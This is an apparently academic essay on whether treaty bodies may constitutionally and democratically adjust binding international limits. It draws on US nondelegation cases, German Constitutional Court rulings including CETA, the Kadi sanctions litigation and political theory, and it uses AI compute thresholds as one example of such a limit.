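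Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority and wrote a concurrence that both sides of the treaty debate can use. He said the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in foreign policy and national security, because the president has constitutional powers of his own there. This seems to favour a treaty limit. But he also objected to giving power to officials whom the president does not control, because voters then have nobody to hold responsible. His objection concerned independent American agencies, and the president has even less control over a majority of foreign states. The latitude Kavanaugh allows in foreign affairs therefore best supports a treaty limit if the president keeps the final decision.

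The next case concerned a law on refrigerants, in which Congress ordered an 85 percent cut in hydrofluorocarbons by 2036 and told EPA to divide the shrinking allowance among companies. A small firm trading as Choice Refrigerants argued that Congress had given EPA no direction on how to divide it. In *IGas Holdings, Inc., et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Pan (2025) rejected the claim for the D.C. Circuit in August. She found that Congress had given direction by modelling the law on earlier refrigerant programmes, under which EPA had allocated allowances by market share.

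No judge on the court asked for a vote on rehearing the case, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*, and the company petitioned the Supreme Court in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had ordered agencies to look for regulations based on unlawful delegations. Its Solicitor General still opposed the petition in *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026). The Supreme Court denied the petition on 22 June, and Clark's *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority* (2026) reports that the justices gave no explanation. A denial leaves the lower court's ruling in place but sets no precedent on the merits.

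These rulings make a nondelegation challenge to a moving statute less likely to succeed, but they do not rule one out. In the refrigerant case, Congress had set the national limits itself, at 60 percent of the baseline from 2024 and 30 percent from 2029, and left EPA to distribute the allowances. A treaty body with power over a threshold would set the limit itself. The FCC also chose a number, but unlike a treaty body, it is an American agency subject to review by US courts.

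### What it takes to meet the objection

The safest method is for Congress to pass a statute for each new limit. This fully answers the lawmaking objection. But it is slow, as the thirteen months for methyl bromide suggest, and Congress may not act at all. If the treaty limit has already taken effect, the United States is in breach in the meantime.

Congress can save most of that time by legislating once. The statute would state the purpose of the limit, set the range within which it can move and name the agency that must implement it. Each change would still need a rulemaking. EPA took nine months to turn the March 2004 exemptions into a rule and 27 months to carry out the 2007 adjustment, although in 2007 the deadline was more than two years away. A shorter statutory deadline could reduce the delay. Congress could act faster still by letting the treaty body's number take effect automatically,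 but that would remove the agency approval on which Kagan relied in 2025.

Requiring new treaty limits to sit before Congress for a set period before they take effect would add a political check. Agreements for civil nuclear cooperation, for example, must generally sit before Congress for ninety days of continuous session. Days during long recesses do not count, so the actual wait can be considerably longer. The Montreal Protocol already allows six months before an adjustment binds the parties. A similar congressional period could run during those months and might add little or no delay.

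This check is weaker than it sounds. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot block executive action by a vote of only one chamber. To stop a new limit, both chambers would have to pass a resolution and the president would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. The president's own delegation may have voted for the limit. Congress could instead require its approval for every change, but then a busy or divided Congress could stop a change by doing nothing.

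If the treaty body's decisions are non-self-executing, a new limit still binds the United States internationally on the treaty's schedule, but under domestic law companies can ignore it until Congress or an agency acts. That delay may not matter much for a slow phase-out with a distant deadline, but it matters much more if a company can finish the prohibited activity before the rulemaking ends.

None of these devices will satisfy someone who thinks the Senate must approve every new international obligation. Even a statute for each change needs only ordinary majorities in Congress, not the two-thirds Senate vote that Article II requires for a treaty. On that view, the treaty needs either an amendment procedure that binds the United States only after Senate consent or a right to refuse each change, and either option would remove the feature that made adjustments attractive.

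## The German constitutional objection

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considers how giving power to a treaty body affects voters, whereas American courts have mostly asked whether the body's decision is law inside the United States. If parliament hands a decision to a body it cannot control, a vote for parliament has less effect, and German citizens can sue on that ground alone. More than 193,000 people sued as voters in the leading German case, which concerned a trade agreement between the European Union and Canada. In the American methyl bromide case, the environmental group got a hearing only because a few of its members would probably develop cancer.

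### From the right to vote to a right to sue

Article 38(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, gives citizens the right to elect the Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court reads this as a right to a vote that can change something. Article 20 adds that all state authority comes from the people, and Article 79(3) forbids any constitutional amendment that affects this principle. Even a unanimous parliament therefore may not transfer so much power that elections lose their meaning. Because the right belongs to each voter, any voter can ask the Court to enforce it.

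Citizens can use this right only to argue that parliament transferred a power by the wrong procedure, that an EU institution acted ultra vires (beyond its powers) in a manifest and structurally significant way, or that a measure damages the unamendable core, which the Court calls Germany's constitutional identity. They cannot use it to challenge a majority decision simply because they think it is unlawful.

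The correct procedure depends on the treaty. Under Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, a treaty that regulates Germany's political relations or concerns a subject of federal legislation needs an act of approval, a statute by which parliament consents to the treaty. Article 24 lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation by ordinary statute, and lets Germany accept limits on its sovereignty to join a system of collective security. Article 23, in its present form since 1992, governs transfers to the EU. These also need the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, and a two-thirds majority in both chambers if they change the substance of the Basic Law.

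German lawyers usually call it a transfer of sovereign powers when an outside body can act directly on people or companies in Germany. A limit that binds only the German state would normally fall under Article 59(2) of the Basic Law.

### From Maastricht to the patent court

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the European Union and set a timetable for a common currency. Complainants argued that the Bundestag was giving away powers without knowing how the Union would use them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in October 1993, but it set a test that it still applies. The act of approval must define the transferred powers, and the programme for using them, clearly enough for parliament to know what it is accepting. The act does not cover major later changes to that programme.

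The judges accepted the currency union because the treaty laid down its stages and conditions. In their view, Germany was not submitting to an automatic process that nobody could control. The Bundestag had also reserved the right to vote before the final stage, and it held that vote in April 1998.

*Breaking with Lisbon* (Knecht, 2025) traces this reasoning to the Court's view of what democracy needs. The judges thought that a people can govern itself only if it has parties, a press and continuing public debate, and that Europe as a whole did not yet have a people in this sense. Legitimacy therefore had to come mainly from national parliaments. A treaty body with worldwide membership is even further from having a people of its own.

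The NATO case concerned a treaty whose meaning had shifted without any change to its text. In April 1999 the alliance's leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept, which provided for military operations beyond the defence of members' territory. The parliamentary group of the PDS, a left-wing party, argued that this amended the 1949 treaty and needed a new act of approval. In November 2001 the Court rejected that argument because it found no intention to amend. It held that the government may help develop a treaty without a new parliamentary vote if the government stays within the programme parliament approved and the alliance still serves peace.

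Only the government had to approve the Strategic Concept, which makes this ruling the most helpful of the German rulings for a flexible treaty. However, its value as a precedent for numerical limits is modest because the Concept created no new binding obligation and the Bundestag kept its vote on each deployment of German troops.

The Court was stricter about the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, which let the EU's heads of government change some decision rules without a new treaty, for example by moving a subject from unanimity to majority voting. A national parliament could stop such a switch by objecting within six months. In June 2009 the Court accepted the treaty but held that Germany's representative may agree to a switch under this general clause only after parliament has approved it by statute. The Court reasoned that a right to object could not replace ratification and that parliament could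 not meet its responsibility by staying silent. If the treaty confined a switch to a well-defined subject, parliament had to approve it but did not need to pass a statute. Germany had to rewrite its accompanying legislation before it could ratify the treaty.

Under a treaty that uses tacit acceptance, a German government that lets the objection deadline pass without asking the Bundestag has a weak constitutional case if the change goes beyond what parliament originally approved.

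In February 2020 the Constitutional Court declared Germany's approval of the Unified Patent Court agreement void because too few members of the Bundestag had voted for it. The 2013 agreement gave the new patent court exclusive jurisdiction over many patent disputes. The Bundestag had approved it in March 2017 with no votes against, but only about 35 members were in the chamber. The agreement took judicial power from German courts and so changed the substance of the Basic Law. Although formally separate, it was so closely tied to the EU that Article 23 and its two-thirds rule applied.

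Three of the eight judges thought voters should not be able to sue over the size of a majority. The other five reasoned that a power is hard to get back once transferred, so voters need protection when the transfer happens. Parliament passed the act again with the required majority in late 2020, and the patent court opened in June 2023.

### CETA's Joint Committee

The EU and Canada signed their Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) in October 2016. Its annexes and protocols are longer than its thirty chapters. A Joint Committee of EU and Canadian representatives can amend the protocols and many of the annexes, add categories to the definition of intellectual property rights, and issue interpretations that bind the agreement's tribunals.

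Article 30.2(2) says that the parties "may" approve the committee's amendments under their internal procedures, so it is unclear whether approval is required. The clause could mean that an amendment needs approval and that each party chooses how to give it. It could also mean that approval is optional, in which case an amendment might bind Germany without a vote in its parliament. The Court called the clause ambiguous and thought the second reading possible.

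The committee acts only by mutual consent, so Canada cannot outvote the EU. But Germany has no seat of its own. The Council sets the EU's position, and its ministers generally decide by qualified majority (55 percent of the member states, with 65 percent of the population). The other members could outvote Germany there, and the EU's representative would then agree to a change that no one answerable to German voters had supported. The Court saw this risk in areas including customs, food safety, telecommunications and government procurement.

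The complaints reached the Court before the Council had voted on provisional application, which would bring most of the agreement into effect while national parliaments were still considering it. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held a hearing on 12 October and ruled the next day. It could not rule out that the committee system violated the principle of democracy, but it refused an injunction because blocking Germany's vote would probably have made the agreement fail and done lasting damage to the reputation of Germany and the EU as negotiating partners. Letting the vote go ahead was less risky if the government obtained safeguards. The judges suggested that one safeguard could be to require a unanimous Council position before the committee amended an annex. Germany also had to be able to end provisional application by itself.

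The Council approved provisional application two weeks later, and its minutes included 38 statements and declarations. The European Commission said in number 18 that it did not intend to propose any amendment or binding interpretation before the German case was over. The Council and the member states recalled in number 19 that positions on committee decisions within the competence of the member states had to be adopted "by common accord". Germany and Austria declared in number 21 that each could end provisional application. The Court accepted in December 2016 that these statements met its conditions.

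### The doubt the Court left open

The final order, of February 2022, rejected the remaining complaints as manifestly unfounded. The judges wrote that it "appears doubtful" whether the committee's decisions would meet the level of democratic legitimation and oversight that the Basic Law requires, but that these concerns "need ultimately not be resolved" in this case. Their reason was that, during provisional application, statement 19 made every EU position in the committee depend on the consent of Germany's representative in the Council.

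Statement 19 may be a weaker safeguard than this suggests. Its wording covers only decisions within the competence of the member states, but the Court relied on the drafting history and context to extend it to every committee decision. If the committee wanted to change a customs annex, which is a matter for the EU alone, the Council could outvote Germany under the literal wording but not under the Court's reading.

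The difference grew in May 2017, when the EU's Court of Justice gave its opinion on a similar agreement with Singapore. It found that the EU alone had competence over everything except portfolio investment and disputes between investors and states. If the same holds for CETA, the literal wording of statement 19 covers very little. The German judges considered this irrelevant because they assessed the government's vote as of October 2016, so they also disregarded the work of CETA's committees since 2017.

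The Commission's promise in statement 18 lasted only until the German case ended, so the 2022 order ended it. The Court also limited its conclusion to provisional application. Once CETA is fully in force, a party that wants to leave must give 180 days' notice, and the investment rules continue to protect existing investments for another twenty years.

The Bundestag approved CETA on 1 December 2022. Three campaign groups had already said in *Campact, Mehr Demokratie und foodwatch erwägen erneute Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CETA* (2022) that they might file a new complaint once an act of approval existed. According to Agence Europe (2024), they announced on 10 January 2024 that they had filed one against the committee system and the arbitration tribunals. The Court does not appear to have published a ruling on the complaint, and until it does, the question it avoided in 2022 remains open.

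Complaints about the World Health Organization (WHO) show how hard it can be to get a ruling on the merits. The Court dismissed one against the planned pandemic treaty because negotiations had not finished and there was no act of approval to challenge. More than 1,600 nearly identical complaints were also pending, according to the news report *Karlsruhe weist Beschwerde gegen künftigen Pandemievertrag zurück*.

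A later case concerned the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, which bind WHO members that do not opt out in time. The amendments took effect internationally in September 2025, and the Bundestag passed an act of approval that November. The complainants argued that the WHO and its director-general would acquire legislative and executive power. In March 2026 the Court refused to admit the complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2026). It found that the complainants had not shown how the act affected them directly, or that Germany had transferred sovereign powers to the WHO in a way the Basic Law forbids. The judges did not examine the opt-out procedure, so the order does not endorse it.

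### Does the Court overprotect parliament?

Many scholars think the Court has defended national parliaments at the expense of the EU's own democratic institutions. Knecht describes how the Court's focus on the Bundestag left the European Parliament only a marginal role. In 2011 and 2014, for example, the Court struck down German rules that kept parties with less than 5 percent, and then 3 percent, of the vote out of the European Parliament. It reasoned partly that this parliament mattered less than a national one, so having many small parties would do less harm there.

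Knecht sees a change in February 2024, when the Court rejected a challenge to a 2 percent minimum that came from EU law. This time the judges accepted that the EU draws legitimacy both from its citizens, through the European Parliament, and from the peoples of its member states. They also held that German institutions must help EU bodies function. The standards of review stayed the same, but Knecht thinks the Court may become friendlier to integration.

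Defenders of strict review reply that treaty committees are different. Verfassungsblog's *Demokratie in der Supra-EU* (2022), a post from the day of the Bundestag's CETA vote, argues that the EU is systematically building a layer of government by committee above itself, and that the Constitutional Court urgently needs to set clear limits. This reply is persuasive for CETA because the European Parliament has a right to information but no vote when the Council sets the EU's position in such a committee. Giving that parliament more weight in legal theory therefore does not give it control over the committee. A worldwide treaty body has no elected parliament.

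The safeguard the Court accepted in the CETA rulings protects governments, so the rulings are also an odd example of overprotecting parliaments. The campaign groups claimed in 2022 that the Joint Committee may not decide without the federal government and the Bundestag, but the order requires only the consent of the German representative in the Council, who acts for the government. The Bundestag can press ministers beforehand and hold them to account afterwards, but the order gives it no vote on each committee decision.

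Critics argue more convincingly that this safeguard, a rule of common accord, protects Germany only by giving every other EU member the same veto. That brings back the holdout problem that a committee with power to amend was meant to reduce. For example, in October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia delayed the signing of CETA by withholding its agreement.

### Conditions for a movable limit

The Court has never ruled on a binding limit that a majority of states can change for all the others, so the conditions for such a power have to be inferred from cases on other questions.

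Most importantly, the Bundestag must be able to tell from the treaty what the body may change, for what purpose and how far. A clause that let a treaty body move a compute threshold between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, to keep it in line with a stated level of capability, would have a good chance of passing the Maastricht test. A clause that allowed any change the body considered necessary for safety would be much harder to reconcile with that test.

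The treaty would also need the right majority in parliament. An ordinary statute under Article 59(2) or Article 24 should normally be enough for a worldwide treaty. If the EU joined, or the treaty body worked closely with EU institutions, Article 23 might apply, and a cautious government would seek a two-thirds majority in both chambers from the start. The patent agreement was delayed by more than three years because the first vote fell short of two-thirds.

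Germany should have its own seat and vote on the treaty body. If the EU represents its members there, the CETA rulings suggest that it should take a common position that Germany has approved. A Montreal-style majority vote is harder to assess, because Germany would take part but could still be outvoted. The Court has accepted majority voting in the EU where parliament had approved it for defined subjects, which suggests that tight bounds on the limit could make up for the lack of a veto. The looser the bounds, the more likely the Court is to insist on German consent.

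The government could strengthen its case by asking the Bundestag before each vote or opt-out deadline. The act of approval could require this, much as the legislation after the Lisbon ruling did for changes to EU decision rules. Six months' notice, as under the Montreal Protocol, would give the Bundestag enough time.

Inside Germany, a ministry could then put each new limit into force by ordinance, as German acts approving shipping conventions already allow for technical amendments. Article 80 of the Basic Law requires the statute to specify the content, purpose and extent of this power, which is stricter than the American intelligible principle test. Keeping the treaty body's decisions out of domestic courts, as Bradley proposed for the United States, would not be enough. CETA already bars anyone from invoking it directly in a domestic legal system, and the German judges still doubted the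 legitimacy of its committee.

The safest time for a challenge is before ratification. Voters can sue as soon as both chambers have passed the act of approval, and according to Knecht, the federal president by established practice then withholds his signature until the Court has ruled. A later challenge could target a German delegate's vote for a new limit, since the Court treated the government's vote on CETA as a reviewable act of German public authority. If Germany voted against the limit and lost, voters would have no such vote to challenge, and Germany would still be obliged to the other states to comply.

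## The democratic objection and the procedures meant to answer it

The German Constitutional Court protects German voters' influence over their national parliament. Political theorists ask more broadly whether voters anywhere could control an international body well enough for it to count as democratic. If they could, a treaty body that changed a limit would only be taking the decision over from another democratic institution. Otherwise, voters would lose some of their say with every such change, even where their constitution allows it.

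### How a vote weakens on its way to a treaty body

The best-known negative answer comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1999), who concluded in *Can international organizations be democratic?* that an international organisation is not a democracy and probably cannot be one. Dahl wrote that citizens find it notoriously hard to control important decisions on foreign affairs even in democratic countries, so there is little reason to expect them to control a system they share with the citizens of other countries. Moravcsik (2004) quotes this core argument in order to dispute it in *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*. Dahl also thought that real public debate would need an international equivalent of parties and candidates competing for office.

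A voter may think a new limit on refrigerants is too strict. She helps elect a parliament, the parliament supports a government, a minister instructs a delegate, and the delegate bargains with the delegates of up to 197 other parties. Her view on refrigerants competes with her views on taxes and schools when she votes, and the delegates may then trade the limit for something else, as they did with HCFCs in 2007.

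Even if voters replace the government, the treaty body's limit stays in force. A new parliament can repeal a domestic agency's rule by statute, but a new government must either persuade the other parties to change a treaty body's rule or withdraw from the treaty. Voters are therefore many steps removed from the decision and also cannot reverse it through an election.

It is unclear what a fair vote among states would be. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, written from an economist's point of view, points out that member states differ vastly in population and are usually not all democracies. If each state has one vote, Tuvalu's 10,000 or so people count for as much as India's 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would correct that but give about a sixth of the votes to the Chinese government, which its citizens cannot remove.

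If voters never had much control over what their government agreed to abroad, as Dahl held, they lose less when a treaty body takes over some of those decisions, which weakens his objection. They also gain at least a little influence over a neighbouring country's emissions, which their own parliament cannot control. Dahl's argument omits this gain, though he knew about it. In 1994 he had written about the conflict between a small political unit, which citizens can influence, and a large one, which can deal with the problems they care about. His 1999 argument shows that moving decisions to the large unit reduces democratic control, but a country might still reasonably accept that loss.

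Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, raised a similar worry in environmental law. He wrote that international lawyers had concentrated on which standards the world needed and how to make them effective, and that the question of legitimacy was only starting to get attention. He expected it to become central as decisions moved from the national to the international level. As a treaty system gains power, its members' original consent can justify less of what it does, and it needs more of the kind of justification that people expect of a government.

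Bodansky's argument is hard to apply because power is a matter of degree. A meeting that moves a phase-out date from 2040 to 2030 has some governmental power, but it cannot tax anyone or send in the police. Consent may still be enough to justify that limited power. The argument explains why a treaty body needs more justification as its powers grow, but it doesn't identify the point at which consent is no longer enough.

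### Unelected bodies at home

Moravcsik thinks critics should compare international bodies with what established democracies actually do, not with an ideal democracy, which no real institution matches, including national parliaments. Established democracies give a great deal of power to people nobody elected. Voters do not decide which medicines are safe. Constitutional courts protect minorities from majorities, and most Europeans would be appalled to elect their judges, as many American states do. Governments also limit their own discretion to make it harder for lobbies to sway them. A tariff, for example, gives a few producers a large gain and costs each consumer very little, so only the producers organise.

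His test case is the European Union in 2004. It could spend no more than about 1.3 percent of the members' combined GDP, and it employed fewer people than a modest European city. Ordinary EU laws needed the support of governments holding at least 70 percent of the weighted votes, more than any national legislature requires for ordinary statutes. EU officials had the most freedom in areas such as central banking and constitutional adjudication, where member states also insulate their own officials. The clearest exception he found was the European Central Bank, which was more independent than any national central bank he knew of.

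Moravcsik also doubts that people would participate more if they had more opportunities to do so. None of the five issues that mattered most to West European voters (health care, education, law and order, pensions and taxes) was mainly an EU responsibility. He thinks people ignored EU politics because it dealt with things they found dull.

This argument works well for fire-extinguisher chemicals but much less well for a limit that decides which countries may build the most powerful AI systems, since voters may care a great deal about that. If apathy is part of the justification for insulating a decision, the justification weakens as people start paying attention. Moravcsik was also sceptical about extending his conclusion beyond Europe. The EU's legitimacy rests on member governments that are influential, democratic and technically competent, and he did not think one could assume the same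 of governments everywhere.

In 2009 he went further in an article with Robert Keohane and Stephen Macedo. They argued that international institutions can make their members more democratic by helping governments resist special interests, protecting the rights of individuals and minorities, and bringing better information and outside views into national debate. On this account, a government that has bound itself to a treaty body's limits can resist a lobby that would otherwise have controlled the policy.

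That justifies taking decisions away from elected representatives only if a country cannot get the same benefits in another way, such as through its own courts or stricter lobbying laws, and if the benefits outweigh the loss of representation. The 2009 article argues more convincingly that the benefits exist than that either condition holds. Insulating decisions from elected representatives can also help a lobby. Drug companies pressed hard for the patent rules that are now part of WTO law, and a national parliament that regrets those rules cannot repeal them.

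In 2006, Allen Buchanan and Keohane proposed a standard between these positions. They argued that state consent was not enough, since many governments do not represent their people, but that it was unrealistic to hold international bodies to the democratic standards that apply to states. On their view, an international body has a right to rule if democratic states continue to consent to it, if it respects basic human rights, and if it does more good than any feasible alternative. It must also do what it professes to do and give outsiders enough information to check whether it meets these conditions and to argue about whether its goals are right.

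Their standard is useful because a body can fail it, and secrecy alone is enough to fail. But continuing consent means little when leaving the treaty would seriously harm a state. The standard also counts only the consent of democracies, which is defensible as philosophy but would be awkward to propose in a treaty that could not work without China.

### What global administrative law asks for

A treaty body that cannot hold elections may still be able to let people challenge what it does. Pettit (2004), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, treats elections and such challenges as belonging to different sides of democracy. On the familiar side, a people asserts its collective will, mainly through elections. On the other, individuals and groups contest particular decisions, for example by demanding reasons or appealing to a court.

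Global administrative law tries to strengthen this ability to contest decisions. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005), which set out the programme, uses the term for the principles and practices that make international rule-makers accountable. Under these, a body would publish what it was considering, take comments from those affected, explain its decision, stay within its legal powers and submit to effective review. Americans expect much of this from the Environmental Protection Agency.

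The problem existed before it had this name. In the nineteenth century, states set up international unions for the post and telecommunications, some of which could make rules that took effect without national ratification. Lawyers of the time studied these unions as a kind of administration, but the idea disappeared from most textbooks after 1945.

Kingsbury and colleagues would apply these requirements to far more than treaty bodies. The requirements would cover informal networks such as the Basel Committee, in which central bankers agree on how much capital banks should hold. They would also cover the Codex Alimentarius Commission, where governments and private groups work out food standards together, private organisations that set technical standards, and national agencies when they carry out an international scheme.

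They have more trouble explaining why any of these bodies is legally required to comply. Treaties rarely set administrative procedures, and those that do usually address states rather than the bodies states create. Customary law comes mainly from what states do. General principles of law require wide agreement among the world's legal systems, and judges seldom rely on them. Kingsbury and colleagues suggest that law could develop from the practice of many kinds of institutions, but they admit that lawyers would disagree about whose practice counts.

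So far the pressure has mostly come from courts. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges faulted the United States for not giving exporting countries a formal chance to be heard when it restricted shrimp imports to protect sea turtles. In 2000 Bosnia's Constitutional Court decided it could review some acts of the international official who supervised the country after its war. The European Court of Human Rights holds that a state which gives powers to an international organisation must ensure people keep roughly equivalent protection of their rights.

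These examples concern particular decisions or countries. Kingsbury and colleagues found much less procedure for general rules, such as treaty limits. International rule-makers did not usually give reasons, and only a few let outsiders take part. The Basel Committee was an exception, posting drafts of its new capital rules online, inviting comments and explaining its revisions. The Montreal Protocol meets some of these demands through its expert assessments and its six months' notice to governments, but it gives companies and citizens no right to have an adjustment reviewed. Global administrative law may not even cover adjustments, because Kingsbury and colleagues exclude treaty-making from their definition and the parties themselves adopt adjustments.

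### Kadi and the sanctions list

In October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council put a Saudi businessman named Yassin Kadi on its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so within days. The committee gave him no hearing and showed him no evidence. To get off the list, he needed a government to take up his case and all fifteen Council members, who make up the committee, to agree.

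Kingsbury and colleagues describe an earlier court case brought by three Swedish citizens of Somali descent, who argued that the committee had listed them by mistake and without due process. An EU court refused them interim relief in May 2002, but soon afterwards the committee removed two of them from the list and created a general procedure for requesting removal. Kingsbury and colleagues call that procedure "highly problematic" because listed people had no rights in it and still depended on a government to speak for them.

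Kadi lost his first case in September 2005. The EU's Court of First Instance held that it could not review measures the Security Council had required, unless they broke the most basic norms of international law. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It reviewed only the EU regulation that carried out the Security Council's decision, and claimed no authority over the Security Council itself. It held that every EU regulation must respect fundamental rights, wherever the policy behind it came from. The EU had told Kadi nothing about the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself and no judge could check the listing. The Court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

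The European Commission then sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again that November. He sued again and won in September 2010. The Court of Justice upheld the result on 18 July 2013, holding that the EU had to support at least one of its reasons with evidence and had supported none. By then the UN committee had removed him from its own list, on 5 October 2012, almost eleven years after listing him.

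Kadi's request for removal went through the Ombudsperson, an office the Security Council created in December 2009 to receive petitions from people on the al-Qaeda list. This was fifteen months after the Court of Justice's first judgment. Other courts and several governments had also criticised the list, but *Kadi* was a powerful cause of the change because European states could not carry out the freezes the Council had ordered if European courts kept annulling them.

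The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the petitioner and reports to the committee. At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments. Under a rule the Council adopted in June 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list after sixty days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Previously a single member could keep a name on the list by objecting quietly in committee. By the time the first Ombudsperson left in 2015, the committee had never overruled her by consensus, and no member had referred a case to the Council.

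By September 2024 the office had completed 108 cases, according to the United Nations (2024). Of these, 102 went through the full process to a committee decision, and 71 of those petitions succeeded. The United Nations reported that the first 70 successful petitions had taken 65 people and 28 organisations off the list.

The 71 successful petitions suggest that the list contained many names that nobody could any longer justify, and that the committee had not found them by itself. The 70 percent success rate does not mean that 70 percent of the listings were mistakes, because the Ombudsperson asks whether the information justifies a listing today. Someone who has left a group can therefore come off the list even if the committee was right to add him. People with hopeless cases may also never apply.

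The Ombudsperson is not a judge, and petitioners often cannot see the confidential evidence against them. In its 2013 judgment the Court of Justice said that even the improved procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The office covers only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, and it depends on the Security Council, the body it checks. The Council last extended the office's mandate in 2024, until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

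*Kadi* is good evidence that courts can force a powerful international body to change its procedures. The courts had leverage because the EU needed its own regulation to carry out the sanctions, and they could annul that regulation. A company that objects to a new treaty limit would have a harder time. Kadi could argue that the committee had the facts about him wrong, but the company usually objects that the limit is bad policy, and a fair hearing about its own facts does not help much with that.

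The World Bank's Inspection Panel, which the Bank's board created in 1993, hears complaints from more people but has less power. Communities that fear harm from a Bank-funded project can complain that staff broke the Bank's policies, such as those on the environment. Kingsbury and colleagues note that the Panel can report and recommend but cannot halt or change a project. Its reports can still influence the Bank, which withdrew from the Arun III dam in Nepal in 1995 after the Panel had investigated it as its first case. But the Panel takes the Bank's policies as given, much as the Ombudsperson does the sanctions regime, so neither offers a way to contest a general rule.

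### Procedure without an electorate

Critics worry that these procedures make a treaty body look more democratic than it is. When the EPA takes comments on a draft rule, it acts under a statute that an elected Congress wrote and can repeal. A treaty body could copy the comment period exactly and still have no elected legislature overseeing it. People might then respect its decisions as they do domestic regulation, although voters would have no more power to reverse them than before.

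Kingsbury and colleagues raise a version of this charge against their own project. They write that describing global rule-making as administration might help legitimate it and so favour those who already hold power. They find it plausible that existing institutions serve rich countries at the expense of poor ones. Most reform proposals would also make those institutions more accountable to northern populations, companies and states, which already have the most influence.

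Commenting on a draft takes time and money, so the people who do it are not a fair sample of those who will live under the final rules. ICLE, an American think tank with corporate funding, complained in 2026 that environmental treaties sustain large "advocacy and compliance ecosystems". The complaint suits its funders, but organised groups, including those funders, do have a large advantage in any open consultation.

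*Inter-Public Legality or Post-Public Legitimacy?* describes how global administrative law has moved away from the will of nation-states and rests both its legality and its legitimacy on "publicness". That helps only if someone can say who the public is, and Kingsbury and colleagues concede that theorists have hardly resolved this for the world as a whole.

They reply mostly by claiming less. They accept that participation and review cannot justify international authority on a fully democratic basis, and that a convincing theory of global democracy is unlikely to arrive soon. For now, they suggest setting democracy partly aside and working on narrower aims, such as preventing abuses of power and protecting rights. That seems right, since refusing Kadi a hearing would not have made the Security Council more democratic and would have left him on the list. But the reply fails when a government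 uses an international consultation to justify not asking its own parliament.

Better procedure can instead help parliament scrutinise a limit before it is adopted. If a treaty body publishes its draft limit and its reasons six months before a vote, legislators can question the minister while the delegation can still change its position. Some of this already happens in the United States, where certain agencies invite public comments before they negotiate international standards, and Congress has required financial regulators to report to it before they agree to recommendations from groups such as the Basel Committee. But Kingsbury and colleagues argue that domestic controls of this kind work better for networks of national officials than for formal international organisations, and that they add to the influence of powerful states, which already have the most.

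### What people say they will accept

Philosophers ask whether a body deserves obedience, but governments also need to know whether people will think it does. Political scientists have begun to test this with survey experiments. They describe an international organisation to randomly chosen groups of people, changing one feature at a time, and compare the groups' answers.

Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*, ran such an experiment in four countries in different parts of the world, covering organisations that deal with the economy, security and climate. Both how an organisation made decisions and what results it achieved affected how legitimate people thought it was. Democratic features, expertise and fairness all mattered. These findings count against both the view that people care only about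 results and the view that only democratic procedure can win them over.

In *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations*, Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera (2022) asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between possible versions of the UN. In most of these countries, respondents on average preferred to keep or increase the UN's authority over member states. They also tended to favour giving decisions to directly elected representatives. Many people therefore seem less attached to state consent than their governments are, but no worldwide treaty body gives decisions to directly elected representatives.

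Nobody in either experiment had lost a job because of a limit that their own government had voted against, and opinions may change quickly once someone does. In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2021) tested how praise and criticism of international organisations affect public opinion of them. Their experiments covered five organisations and nearly 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Criticism moved opinion more than praise did. Messages from national governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves, and it made little difference whether the messages were about procedure or results. A treaty body with exemplary procedures could therefore still lose public support in a country whose government campaigned against it.

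## The sovereigntist objection in American politics

The United States is among the governments that campaign against international bodies, and it draws on an argument that American conservatives developed around 2000. These conservatives object to giving anyone outside the American constitutional system final authority over what Americans must do. They are not isolationists, and most accept alliances and trade agreements.

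### Who gets the last word

John Bolton, who later became Donald Trump's national security adviser, wrote the polemical version of the sovereigntist objection. *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (Bolton 2000) divides Americans into a small party of "Globalists", mostly professors, journalists and activists, and "Americanists", who are nearly everyone else.

Bolton's best argument is that a campaign group that loses at home can argue its case again at an international conference, with foreign allies, and bring the result home as a world standard. It can do this even though an election has already settled who may negotiate for the country, including on behalf of people who voted for the losing side. His example is the death penalty, which American voters had debated for decades and kept before a UN investigator recommended human rights training for American judges. Bolton admits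 that companies can use the same route. The argument also applies to ordinary treaties, but it is stronger against a treaty body's decisions because the Senate does not vote on them afterwards.

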